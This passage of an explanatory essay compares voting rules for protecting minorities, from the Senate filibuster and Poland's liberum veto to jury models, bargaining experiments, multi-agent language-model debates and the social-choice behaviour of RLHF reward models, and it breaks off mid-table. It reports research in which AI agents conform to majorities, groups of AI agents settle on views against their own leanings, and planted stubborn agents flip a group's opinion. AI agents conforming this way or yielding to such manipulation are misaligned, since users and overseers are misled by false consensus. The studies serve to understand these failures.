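McGann's theorem still holds here, but it is little comfort to the Blues. Once the Reds' favourite outcome is in force, the Blues can't overturn it whether a change needs three votes or four. But if the status quo is something else, the Reds can impose their favourite alone if a change needs three votes, whereas they need a Blue to agree if it needs four. The theorem misses this difference because it compares only the worst outcomes that could persist under each rule.

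*Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) argues that members of persistent minorities are unequal even when every vote counts the same, because having many allies is itself a form of power. Political equality may therefore require institutions that depart from strict majority rule. One such institution is federalism, which lets regions make some decisions themselves. Federalism can help a minority that forms a majority in its own region, but not one that is spread evenly across the country.

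### The filibuster and civil rights

In the United States Senate, a minority can block a bill by refusing to let debate end, a tactic called a filibuster. From 1917, senators could end debate with a two-thirds vote, and since 1975 ending debate on most bills has required three fifths of the Senate. Southern senators used the filibuster to resist civil rights laws. The House passed bills against lynching in 1922, 1937 and 1940, but the Senate passed none of them. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 passed only after 71 senators voted to end more than two months of debate.

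In these cases, the filibuster protected a minority of senators who were defending segregation. Black southerners needed new laws, so a rule that made laws harder to pass hurt them. They were usually outnumbered in their own states, where many could not vote, but their cause could win a majority in Congress with support from other states. This supports Madison's argument for a large republic.

In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) accept that a minority veto could be justified if it protected basic rights or the democratic process. They object that US senators routinely use the filibuster to protect the interests of the minority party. Australia, Canada, France and Britain all let a simple majority end parliamentary debate, and Finland abolished a similar rule in 1992.

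Levitsky and Ziblatt also point out that Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden give majorities unusually wide powers, and that each scored at least 97 out of 100 on Freedom House's 2024 index of political rights and civil liberties. The United States scored 83. The comparison shows that a democracy can protect rights without a filibuster. It can't show that abolishing one improves rights, because the five countries also have independent courts and elect their parliaments in ways that produce coalition governments.

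### The liberum veto in Poland

The liberum veto, which Calhoun admired, allowed a single member to block the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, giving dissenters much more power than the filibuster does. In 1652, a deputy acting alone used it to break up a session for the first time. Of about 150 parliaments between 1573 and 1763, roughly a third passed no laws. Powerful nobles and foreign governments could block reform by bribing a single deputy.

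Polish nobles could get round the veto by forming a league called a confederation, because a parliament held under one could decide by majority vote. One such parliament abolished the veto in the constitution of 1791. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country between them.

The veto was one of several causes of Poland's collapse. Poland also had stronger neighbours and a weak army, and the veto made the army harder to reform because one deputy could block the taxes this required. The veto also protected only nobles. Peasants, who were most of the population and often serfs, had no deputies of their own, so by preserving the status quo, the veto also preserved their serfdom.

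### Unanimity in the European Union

In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the 27 member states vote on laws and policies. Most laws need the support of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the EU's population. In 2026 the Council still requires unanimity for taxation, most foreign policy, the long-term budget and the admission of new members.

The EU's unanimity rule protects small countries. Malta, with just over half a million people, can prevent much larger states from imposing a common tax policy on it. The rule also lets states use the veto offensively, to seek concessions on other issues. In 2020 Cyprus held up sanctions against officials in Belarus for weeks, though it did not object to them, because it wanted the EU to act against Turkey for drilling for gas in waters that Cyprus claimed.

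Unanimity favours an existing policy only if the policy continues automatically, so whoever decides whether it expires also decides whom a veto helps. EU sanctions against Russia expire unless all the member states renew them, so a single state can end sanctions that the other 26 want to keep. In December 2025 the Council used an emergency economic power, which requires only a qualified majority, to keep Russia's central-bank assets frozen without regular renewals. Hungary and Slovakia could therefore no longer end the freeze with a veto.

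Rae thought consensus could last in the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, because any member could leave and deny the others the benefits of cooperation. National governments have less need for consensus, because they can force dissenters to obey, tolerate a few defectors or find other partners. When Britain left the EU in 2020, the other members carried on without it, which suggests that the EU has become more like a national government in this respect.

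### Thresholds only for removing rights

Defenders of high thresholds can still argue that these rules protect people whom the status quo already treats fairly. A minority that can worship freely, for example, has more to fear from a new law than from inaction. A group could therefore require a supermajority to remove rights but only a simple majority to extend them. Under this arrangement, 51 senators could have ended segregation in 1964, but restoring it would have taken many more.

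If a majority takes away a minority's vote, the minority can't join a later coalition to get it back. Levitsky and Ziblatt therefore want to put both individual liberties and the democratic process beyond the reach of temporary majorities, which gives their proposal a clear advantage over McGann's. They suggest that changing basic democratic rights should require two thirds of a two-chamber legislature or the approval of two successive parliaments. They cite Tanzania after independence, where the ruling party used its huge parliamentary majority to establish a one-party state.

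Buchanan and Tullock also wanted higher thresholds for decisions that could impose very large losses. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* adds that a change should need fewer votes when its supporters are likely to care strongly about it, as with laws that extend rights.

The group must still decide which changes remove a right. Opponents of the Civil Rights Act argued that it took away business owners' freedom to choose their customers. If the Senate had accepted that description, the higher threshold would have protected segregation. A threshold also fails if the majority is large enough to meet it. In Hungary in 2010, the Fidesz party won 53% of the party-list vote but about two thirds of the seats, which let it write a new constitution without any other party's support.

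### Who gains from inaction

The best threshold for protecting a minority depends on how the status quo treats that minority and whether it can find allies in later votes:

| | The status quo treats the minority fairly | The status quo harms the minority |
|---|---|---|
| **Majorities shift** | Majority rule offers a chance to win back losses; a higher threshold makes them less likely | Majority rule offers the best chance of change |
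| **The same majority always wins** | A higher threshold helps if the minority is large enough to block changes | Neither rule helps |

Before a group chooses a voting rule, it can check past votes to see whether the same agents keep losing, and current laws to see who would benefit if nothing changed. The answers may differ by subject. For example, a linguistic minority might often be on the winning side in votes about taxes but lose every vote about schools.

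The hardest case is a persistent minority that the status quo already harms. It can't win under majority rule, and a higher threshold only lets it block changes that would make its position worse. To improve its position, it needs a chance to change policy, through means such as storable votes, extra weight after repeated losses, a court that enforces its rights, or a larger group in which it can find allies.

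## What groups of people, animals and AI agents do under each rule

A voting rule protects a minority only if agents use it roughly as its defenders expect, and experiments can test whether they do. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to hold out for better terms when a decision needs everyone's consent, while the jury theorem assumes that voters choose the answer they think is right.

In some experiments, every member wants the group to find the right answer to a question. In others, members want different outcomes, for example because they are dividing money. A majority can exploit a minority only when their interests conflict, so the first kind of experiment can show how accurate a rule is but provides very little evidence about tyranny.

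### Juries that need every vote

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argued in *Convicting the Innocent* that requiring all jurors to agree can make innocent defendants more likely to be convicted, even though the rule seems to protect them. This can happen if jurors think about when their votes would change the verdict.

Suppose a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and each of six jurors has one private piece of evidence that points to the truth 70% of the time. If conviction requires a unanimous vote, one juror can acquit the defendant, so a juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other five all vote to convict. If those five vote according to their evidence, they all have evidence of guilt. A juror whose evidence suggests innocence should therefore vote to convict, because the five pieces of evidence of guilt outweigh the one of innocence.

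If every juror reasoned this way, they would all vote to convict whatever their evidence, and their votes would carry no information. The stable outcome lies in between. Jurors with evidence of guilt always vote to convict, and the others do so just often enough that neither vote is better for them. If jurors consider a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, the model gives these results:

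| Jurors | Chance that a juror with evidence of innocence votes to convict | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 14% | 50% |
| 6 | 65% | 19% | 48% |
| 12 | 82% | 21% | 48% |

When conviction requires a unanimous vote, adding jurors makes innocent defendants more likely to be convicted. If four votes out of six are enough to convict, jurors have no reason to vote against their evidence, and the jury convicts 7% of innocent defendants and acquits 26% of guilty ones. Majority rule makes both errors less often than unanimity does.

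The rate of wrongful convictions depends on how sure jurors want to be before they convict. If they convict only when they are at least 90% sure, a jury of 12 convicts about 0.5% of innocent defendants. That is much lower than 21%, but with honest voting it would be about one in two million.

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the argument in the laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Groups of three or six had to guess which of two jars the experimenters had picked. One jar held seven red balls and three blue, and the other held seven blue and three red. Each member privately saw one ball, and then the group voted under majority rule or unanimity. Some groups took a straw poll first.

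Many participants voted against their own evidence. In groups without a straw poll, those whose ball suggested "innocence" voted to "convict" 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. The theory predicts 31% and 65%. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's main claim.

Both results can be true because small departures from the theory can greatly change outcomes under unanimity. If jurors who see evidence of innocence vote to convict 48% of the time instead of 65%, a jury of six convicts about 7% of innocent defendants instead of 19%. One juror who votes to acquit by mistake also prevents a conviction under unanimity, whereas under majority rule the others can outvote that juror.

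Real juries also talk before they vote, and if they can't agree, the usual result is a mistrial, not an acquittal. Peter Coughlan added both features to the model in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997). If an acquittal also needs every vote, a juror's vote matters both when all the others want to convict and when they all want to acquit, so the juror can no longer assume that the others have evidence of guilt. Coughlan identified general conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

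In a 2011 experiment, the economists Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv let some laboratory groups exchange messages freely before voting. Majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules produced clearly different results when members could not exchange messages. When they could, most of the difference disappeared and the groups did better under every rule, because members usually revealed their evidence. The voting rule may therefore matter less to a jury's accuracy than whether the jurors share what they know.

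### AI agents with a question to answer

Researchers have run similar comparisons with language models, AI systems that produce text. In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model, often told to play different experts, discuss a question and then settle on one answer.

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways for AI agents to settle on an answer. In the four voting protocols, agents cast one vote each, ranked the proposed answers, approved as many as they liked, or divided up to 25 points among them. In the three consensus protocols, agents revised an answer until more than half, more than 66%, or all of them agreed with it. Each debate had three agents, and the main results came from Llama 3 8B, a small model released in 2024.

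The table gives average scores out of 100. The voting averages leave out approval voting. The single agent reasoned step by step before answering.

| Task | Single agent | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
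| StrategyQA (reasoning in several steps) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

On average, consensus scored 2.8 points higher than voting on the three knowledge tasks, and voting scored 13.2 points higher on the three reasoning tasks. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus makes agents check one another's facts, while voting lets them explore several lines of reasoning.

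Two thirds of voting's average advantage came from one benchmark, MuSR, and the advantage on StrategyQA was only 0.2 points. If each MuSR mystery has two suspects, as is standard, guessing would score about 50, so a score of 28 may partly reflect answers in an unusable form.

The experiment also provides little evidence about supermajorities. In a group of three, the threshold can only be one, two or three agents, so the 66% protocol must have the same threshold as one of the other two consensus protocols. Accordingly, the three protocols had similar scores. The clearest effect of a stricter threshold was that it helped the agents recognise when the text did not answer a SQuAD question.

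Approval voting failed in 59% of debates because the agents often approved every answer, which produced a tie. Like approval voting, the veto rules depend on agents refusing some options, so agents this agreeable would use a veto poorly.

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested debate among agents on 264 questions from Japanese law. Each question gave the agents a legal rule and asked whether a statement followed from it. For example, the law lets an adult under guardianship buy daily necessities, so it does not follow that the guardian may cancel such a purchase. In the consensus version, agents tried to reach unanimity but accepted two-thirds agreement if they ran out of time. In the voting version, they discussed the question and then ranked the answers.

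The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three years of questions. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. The column for one model gives the result of asking it three times without discussion and taking the most common answer.

| Model | One model, asked three times | Debate with consensus | Debate with voting |
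|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.7 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1 | 64.5 | 68.5 |

The two larger models did better with consensus, and the two smaller ones with voting. Nguyen and colleagues think capable models can correct one another in discussion, while weaker models too easily accept another model's mistake. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the study tested only four models and each gap between consensus and voting was roughly six to eleven questions. Ability also doesn't fully explain the pattern, because Qwen3-30B scored slightly lower than Qwen3-8B when each worked alone.

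The first column matters more when choosing a rule. For the strongest and the weakest model, a simple majority of three separate answers beat both kinds of debate. Both studies also found that accuracy tended to rise with more agents and fall with more rounds of discussion. Kaesberg and colleagues raised scores by up to 3.3 points when each agent drafted an answer before seeing the others', and by up to 7.4 points when they limited communication between agents. For these models, discussion seems to have spread mistakes at least as easily as it corrected them.

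### Why a hundred copies are not a hundred voters

Even without discussion, copies of one model fit poorly with the jury theorem's assumption that voters judge independently. They have the same training, so a question that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. Randomness in how a model writes its answers can make the copies answer differently, but they still have the same knowledge.

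As more copies of the model vote, their accuracy levels off, as it does for voters who share misleading evidence. It approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

Statisticians express the loss of independence as an effective group size. If the correlation between any two votes is ρ, then the share of correct votes among N copies varies as much as it would among

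N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from the same model. At 0.53, a hundred copies are worth about 1.9 independent voters, and at 0.97 they are worth barely more than one. More copies can't help much, because the effective size never exceeds 1/ρ.

Using a mix of models has limited benefit because different models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that errors overlapped heavily in a panel of models that evaluated other models' answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But when models were wrong, they chose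 the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

That result shows that a large majority of AI agents is much weaker evidence than an equally large majority of independent voters. It doesn't show that a majority is always worse than its best member. To follow its best member, a group has to know who that is, and it may find out only after checking the answers.

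### Panels that are right but look divided

Independent advisers can leave the person reading their answers with a visible disagreement even when the majority is right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often a panel shows "visible dissent", defined as at least two votes on each side. As the panel grows, the chance of a correct majority and the chance of visible dissent both approach 100%. If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, the chance of visible dissent approaches 100% faster.

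The boundary is where two other chances shrink equally quickly as advisers are added. If each adviser is right with probability p, each extra adviser multiplies the chance that the panel is nearly unanimous by about p, and the chance of a wrong majority by about 2√(p(1 − p)). The two factors are equal when p = 4(1 − p), or p = 0.8. At p = 0.7 they are 0.7 and about 0.92, so the chance of near-unanimity shrinks much faster than the chance of a wrong majority.

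If six advisers are each right 60% of the time, they are more likely to split with at least two on each side (73%) than to have a correct majority (68%, if a coin toss settles ties). At 70% accuracy, this first happens with 14 advisers, and at 75% with 32. At 80% or above it never happens, but even accurate panels often disagree. Twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time have a correct majority in more than 99.999% of cases, but at least two of them dissent about 61% of the time.

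Disagreement therefore doesn't mean that a vote has failed, but the size of the majority still matters. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in about 94% of all cases. When the vote is 8 to 6, the majority is right only 84% of the time, so it is sensible for a user to trust a narrow vote less.

These figures are for advisers whose errors are independent. When Sasahara and colleagues simulated advisers with correlated errors, the panels split less often. A panel of copies can therefore look more united than a panel of independent advisers but be less reliable.

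### Dividing money

A model outvoted on a question about Colombian law loses nothing and may benefit from being corrected. In the 100-agent example, the outvoted agents are not mistaken, but they get an outcome they dislike. A rule could therefore produce excellent answers to exam questions and still let 55 agents take everything from the other 45. Bargaining experiments are closer to this problem because each person's gain is somebody else's loss.

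Suppose three people are dividing 100 units. One of them, picked at random, proposes a division. If it fails, the sum shrinks by a tenth and the group picks a proposer at random again. Each person can then expect an average of 30 units, a third of the remaining 90. Under majority rule, a selfish proposer should therefore offer 30 to one person, nothing to the other, and keep 70. Under unanimity, the proposer should offer 30 to each and keep 40. In theory, the first proposal will pass under either rule.

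The economists Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg compared majority rule and unanimity in bargaining experiments published in 2013 and 2015. First proposals failed more often under unanimity, and more often in larger groups. Many participants rejected offers below an equal share even when waiting was likely to cost them money.

Such refusals block agreement more often under unanimity, because the proposer needs more votes. Suppose anyone who receives a reasonable offer accepts it 80% of the time. In a group of seven, a proposer under majority rule needs three other votes and gets them 51% of the time. Under unanimity, the proposer needs six and gets them 26% of the time.

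The shares were also more equal under unanimity, where proposers had to offer everyone something. Under majority rule, they often gave nothing to people whose votes they didn't need. These results match the two costs in Buchanan and Tullock's model, since unanimity took longer and majority rule let some members gain at others' expense.

Any two of the three people in these experiments can form a majority, and anyone may be the next proposer, so a person who gets nothing in one round may do well in another. The results show that people will exclude someone when a rule allows it, but not what happens when a majority always excludes the same person.

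*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes a 1994 case study of a citizens' task force on a disputed public-housing proposal. In its first year, the task force used consensus and reached a decision, but the process was long and some members were unhappy with the result. In its second year, it required a two-thirds vote. Members felt they had more influence, but some disrupted the voting by deliberately staying away, and the process failed. One task force can't show which rule is better, especially because the members already knew one another's positions by the second year.

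### Animals that travel together

Animals that live in groups also have conflicting needs. If a herd splits up, its members lose the protection of numbers, so they must leave a feeding ground together even if some are still hungry.

In *Group Decision-Making in Animals* (2003), the biologists Larissa Conradt and Tim Roper modelled groups in which one leader decides and groups in which the members share the decision. Under most conditions, the leader's decisions left the other members, and the group as a whole, considerably worse off than shared decisions did.

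For example, suppose five animals would like to leave after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 hours, and each hour too early or too late is equally bad for an animal. If the group leaves once a majority is ready, it leaves after 3 hours, which is a total of 11 hours away from the animals' preferred times. If one animal decides for all, the total is between 11 and 30 hours depending on which one it is, and averages 16. Following a leader with unusual needs does the group a lot of harm, which majority rule avoids because it never picks an extreme time.

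Conradt and Roper concluded that shared decisions are better mainly because they are less extreme, not because every member has a say. A leader who chose the group's median preferred time would do as well as a vote. Following a leader who knew more than the others, for instance about where to find food, helped only when the group was small and the difference in knowledge was large.

A threshold above a simple majority can be better when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If leaving an hour too early is twice as bad as leaving an hour too late, the total harm is lowest when the group waits until two thirds of its members are ready. For the same reason, a higher threshold was better for Rae's committee member when unwanted changes were worse than missed ones. But the animal that wants to stay for 10 hours still has to leave too early. If its needs always differ from the others', as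 a nursing mother's might, it is a persistent minority.

In a 2015 paper, Ariana Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues studied how a troop of wild olive baboons in Kenya decided where to go. They fitted 25 of the animals with GPS collars that recorded their positions every second, and looked for moments when some baboons set off and others either followed or stayed put. Dominant baboons were no more likely than others to attract followers. When two groups set off in similar directions, the rest usually took a path between them. When the directions were far apart, the rest chose one, usually the larger group's.

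This looks similar to majority rule, with compromise where compromise is possible. The same pattern can arise if each animal responds only to its neighbours, so it doesn't show that baboons count votes. Not all baboons behave this way. In Namibia, Andrew King and colleagues found in 2008 that groups of chacma baboons followed a dominant male to patches of food that the researchers had set out, although the male ate much of the food and many followers got little. Groups may therefore follow a leader even when a shared decision would be better for most members.

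### AI agents that follow the majority

AI agents can also converge on one option without a formal vote. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly assigned each agent in a group one of two meaningless options. The researchers then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it what all the others currently supported, and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier choices, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority. *Science Advances* published the work in August 2026.

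Most of the models tended to choose whichever option was more popular. The probability that an agent picks an option was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where m is the share of agents who support the option minus the share who oppose it. The researchers call β the majority force. If β is 0, the agent ignores the others and picks at random. If β is 1 and 60% of the others support an option, the agent picks it about 60% of the time, so a small majority has no tendency to grow. If β is 3, the agent picks it about 77% of the time. Once support reaches 77%, the next agent picks it about 96% of the time, and soon the whole group agrees.

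A larger group needs a stronger majority force to reach full agreement, about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. But for most of the models, the force weakened as the group grew. Each model therefore had a size beyond which agreement was very unlikely in any reasonable time. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had a strong enough majority force at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. These are all older models, and GPT-4 Turbo's result at 1,000 came from a single run.

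De Marzo says in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) that the results show "a basic ingredient" of cooperation but not that agents can work together on complex tasks. No agent had a reason to prefer either option, so the results also don't show a majority oppressing anybody. They do show that AI agents can become unanimous through imitation alone, so their unanimity is poor evidence that the option they chose is good.

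Imitation matters more when agents begin with a preference. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on subjects such as social justice and the environment. They added a term h for the model's own leaning, so the probability became ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}. If β is 3 and h is 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group picks its favoured opinion about 77% of the time, but only 3% of the time when 90% of the others hold the opposite opinion.

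One model, Gemma 3 27B, leaned towards classifying people by the gender they identify with instead of their biological sex. Groups of 50 copies that began evenly divided always settled on that view. But when 90% of the copies began with the opposite view, nearly every group settled on the opposite view. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the model's leaning was strong enough to prevail whatever mix of views the group started with.

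Groups of Gemma agents could get stuck in a position against their members' own leaning on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. Outsiders can exploit this by adding agents that never change their minds. On the question of gender and sex, adding 35 such agents to a group of 50 reversed its opinion, and the group kept the new opinion after they left. On energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

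People also conform to the majority. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants repeated a group's plainly wrong answer about the length of a line roughly a third of the time. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports follow-up research suggesting that conformity can also lead AI models to accept wrong answers and unsafe values.

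This resembles the social pressure that worried Mill, because a minority view disappears without anyone forbidding it. But Mill was concerned about people who suffer when they give up their opinions or way of life. The experiments measure how often agents change their answers, and give no reason to think that changing an answer harms the agent.

### Groups that settle on what their members disfavour

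A group of AI agents can end up with an option its members disfavour even if no agent sees what the majority thinks. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026). In each round, two agents each choose one of two words, and both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. An agent remembers only its own recent rounds and never learns that it belongs to a larger population, according to one author's research group (NERDS, 2026).

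The researchers tested four models with 11 pairs of words. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible set of remembered rounds, and used those probabilities to simulate populations of many sizes. They ran each 24-agent game 1,000 times.

The populations' choices differed from their members' initial preferences in three ways. Some populations almost always agreed on a word that their members had only slightly preferred. Others consistently settled on one word although their members had begun with no preference. Still others settled on the word their members had at first been less likely to choose. For example, Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

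Such a reversal is possible because an agent's initial preference guides its choices only until the agent has past rounds to remember. After that, its choices depend on how it responds to matches and failures. If agents switch to one word more readily than to the other, that word can spread even though few agents chose it at the start.

The agents in these groups aim to match their partners, and either word would serve equally well, so none of them loses in the way that group C loses when x wins in the 100-agent example. A preference here is only a tendency to choose one word more often, so the result is better evidence about how conventions form than about how majorities treat minorities.

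Group size also changed the result. Larger populations were more predictable in every case, and above a certain threshold, those that reached agreement always settled on the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Someone who knew these patterns could sometimes influence the outcome by choosing the number of agents, much as a chair can by choosing the order of votes.

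## How AI systems combine the preferences of many people

A model's leanings come partly from its training, which already combines the preferences of many people. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. They then tune the language model to write answers that score well.

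Annotators sometimes disagree because they want different things, but developers have usually treated disagreement as noise around one correct judgement. That makes sense for a question such as whether a sum is right. The reward model must give each answer a single score even when annotators want different things, so training it acts as a decision rule, even if nobody meant to choose one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on that rule.

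### Why a reward model ranks answers by Borda score

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, the model predicts that an annotator will prefer a to b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that 73% of annotators will prefer the higher-scoring answer.

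Suppose the developers know, for every pair of answers a and b, the share of annotators P(a, b) who prefer a to b, and the reward model can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues show that the fitted rewards then rank the answers in the same order as their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative, which is proportional to its count of Borda points.

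The proof takes a few lines. If all pairs are equally common, fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that minimise

−Σ P(a, b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)), summed over all ordered pairs.

At the minimum, a small change in r(a) makes no difference to this sum. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for each answer a,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a, b), summed over all other answers b.

The right-hand side is the answer's Borda score multiplied by the number of other answers. The left-hand side is the reward model's prediction of that total. Counting a comparison of a with itself as a tie adds one half to both sides. The left-hand side is then the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used this equation in 1929 to rank players in tournaments.

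To apply the equation to the 100-agent example, suppose that x, y, z and s are four answers and that the agents are annotators who always choose the answer they rank higher. Only differences between rewards matter, so the table sets the average reward to zero.

| Answer | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| x | 55% | 0.17 |
| y | 72% | 0.73 |
| z | 48% | −0.05 |
| s | 25% | −0.84 |

The reward model ranks y first, although 55 of the 100 annotators prefer x to y. It correctly predicts each answer's total number of wins, but it also predicts that only 36% of the annotators would choose x over y.

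Tuning then magnifies the differences. In the idealised case, the tuned model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times eᵏʳ, where k is the strength of the tuning. If the original model gave the four answers equally often, the tuned model gives y 45% of the time when k is 1 and 92% of the time when k is 5.

### The Copeland rule

Before fitting the reward model, many developers collect several judgements on each pair and keep only the majority's choice, discarding the size of the majority. Every P(a, b) then becomes 1 or 0, so an answer's average is the share of pairwise majority votes that it wins. Ranking options by this share is called the Copeland rule.

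In the 100-agent example, x wins all three of its majority votes, y wins two, z wins one and s wins none. The Copeland rule therefore puts x first, while the Borda count puts y first. A step that looks like cleaning the data has changed the winner from y to x, which 45 annotators rank last.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that training from human feedback picks the Condorcet winner if a single evaluator labels each comparison. One label per pair can't record a split vote, so this is close to the Copeland case. But that evaluator may belong to a minority, so the option that wins among the labels may not win among the population.

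### When every annotator can be overruled

If every annotator prefers one answer to another, both rules rank the preferred answer higher. Real reward models can fail to do even this, because they calculate scores from features of the text rather than setting each answer's score separately. Using features lets them score answers that no annotator has seen.

In an extreme case, a reward model's only input might be the length of an answer. If annotators usually preferred longer answers, it would learn to reward length, and would then misrank any pair in which all of them preferred the shorter one. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such failures can occur in any reward model that adds up weighted features, for a wide range of training methods. They also describe later work that extends the proof to more complex models. Unanimous preferences are rare in practice, but the result shows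 that a real reward model may not keep the properties of the voting rule it approximates.

### Broad appeal and submerged minorities

The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. In the 100-agent example, this helps groups B and C, who both rank x last. Critics complain that the Borda count also favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

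This protection works only when there is a compromise answer to choose. If 80 annotators prefer answer a, 20 prefer answer b, and there is no third answer, the Borda count gives the same result as majority rule. Tuning can then remove the minority's answer almost completely. If a model originally gave both answers equally often, after tuning it gives b 20% of the time when k is 1, which matches the minority's share, but only 1.5% of the time when k is 3.

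A minority can lose out even when its wishes don't conflict with the majority's. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) modelled two groups with different preferences for film reviews. The larger group cared only that reviews were positive, and the smaller group cared only that they were short. Short, positive reviews would have pleased everyone, but a model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length.

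They also prove that a model trained on a single reward must serve some groups worse than a model tuned for them alone would. The minimum shortfall grows as the group gets smaller and its preferences become more distinctive. They call this an impossibility result, which makes it sound more surprising than it is, since no single model can be ideal for people who want different things. The loss with the film reviews is more worrying because it was avoidable.

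*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) points out that annotators who understood this would have a reason to lie, as voters sometimes do under the Borda count. The paper proposes estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that an average may hide a disagreement. In the paper's experiments, the method also made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

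### How near-duplicate answers change the result

An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers the annotators compare it with, so including several almost identical answers can affect the scores. Language models often produce such answers, though candidates this similar are rare in elections.

Suppose the model writes twelve versions of x in the 100-agent example, along with one each of y, z and s, and the annotators split evenly between the versions of x. Each version of x now wins 51.1% of its comparisons on average. Answer y wins only 50.7%, because it is compared with x, its strongest rival, twelve times instead of once. The versions of x overtake y, although nobody's preferences have changed. A majority could affect the veto core in a similar way by adding copies of its favourite proposal, but here the effect can happen by accident.

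*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) tests this with answers that a language model wrote on different topics. Adding near-duplicates substantially changed the rewards for art and romance. The paper's remedy is to weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents. Twelve versions of x would then count for about as much as one. With this weighting, the rewards in the paper's test barely changed.

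The remedy needs a measure of how similar two answers are, and somebody has to choose it. Two replies to a question about abortion might differ only by the word "not". They would count as duplicates under a measure based on wording, even though annotators would see that they take opposite positions.

### How much welfare can be lost

Comparisons also don't show how strongly people care. If half the annotators strongly prefer a and half strongly prefer b, each answer wins half the comparisons, just as it would if nobody cared. Asking each annotator for two comparisons can help, because someone with a strong preference will usually give the same reply twice and someone who is indifferent often won't. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population.

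Researchers measure the possible loss by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could give people to the average utility they get from the method's model. A distortion of 5 means that people might get only a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

The known bounds assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with utility differences multiplied by a number η. When η is 1, an annotator with a full unit at stake picks the better answer 73% of the time. When η is 5, the figure is 99%. For large η, and with no limit on how far tuning can change the model, the bounds are:

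| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
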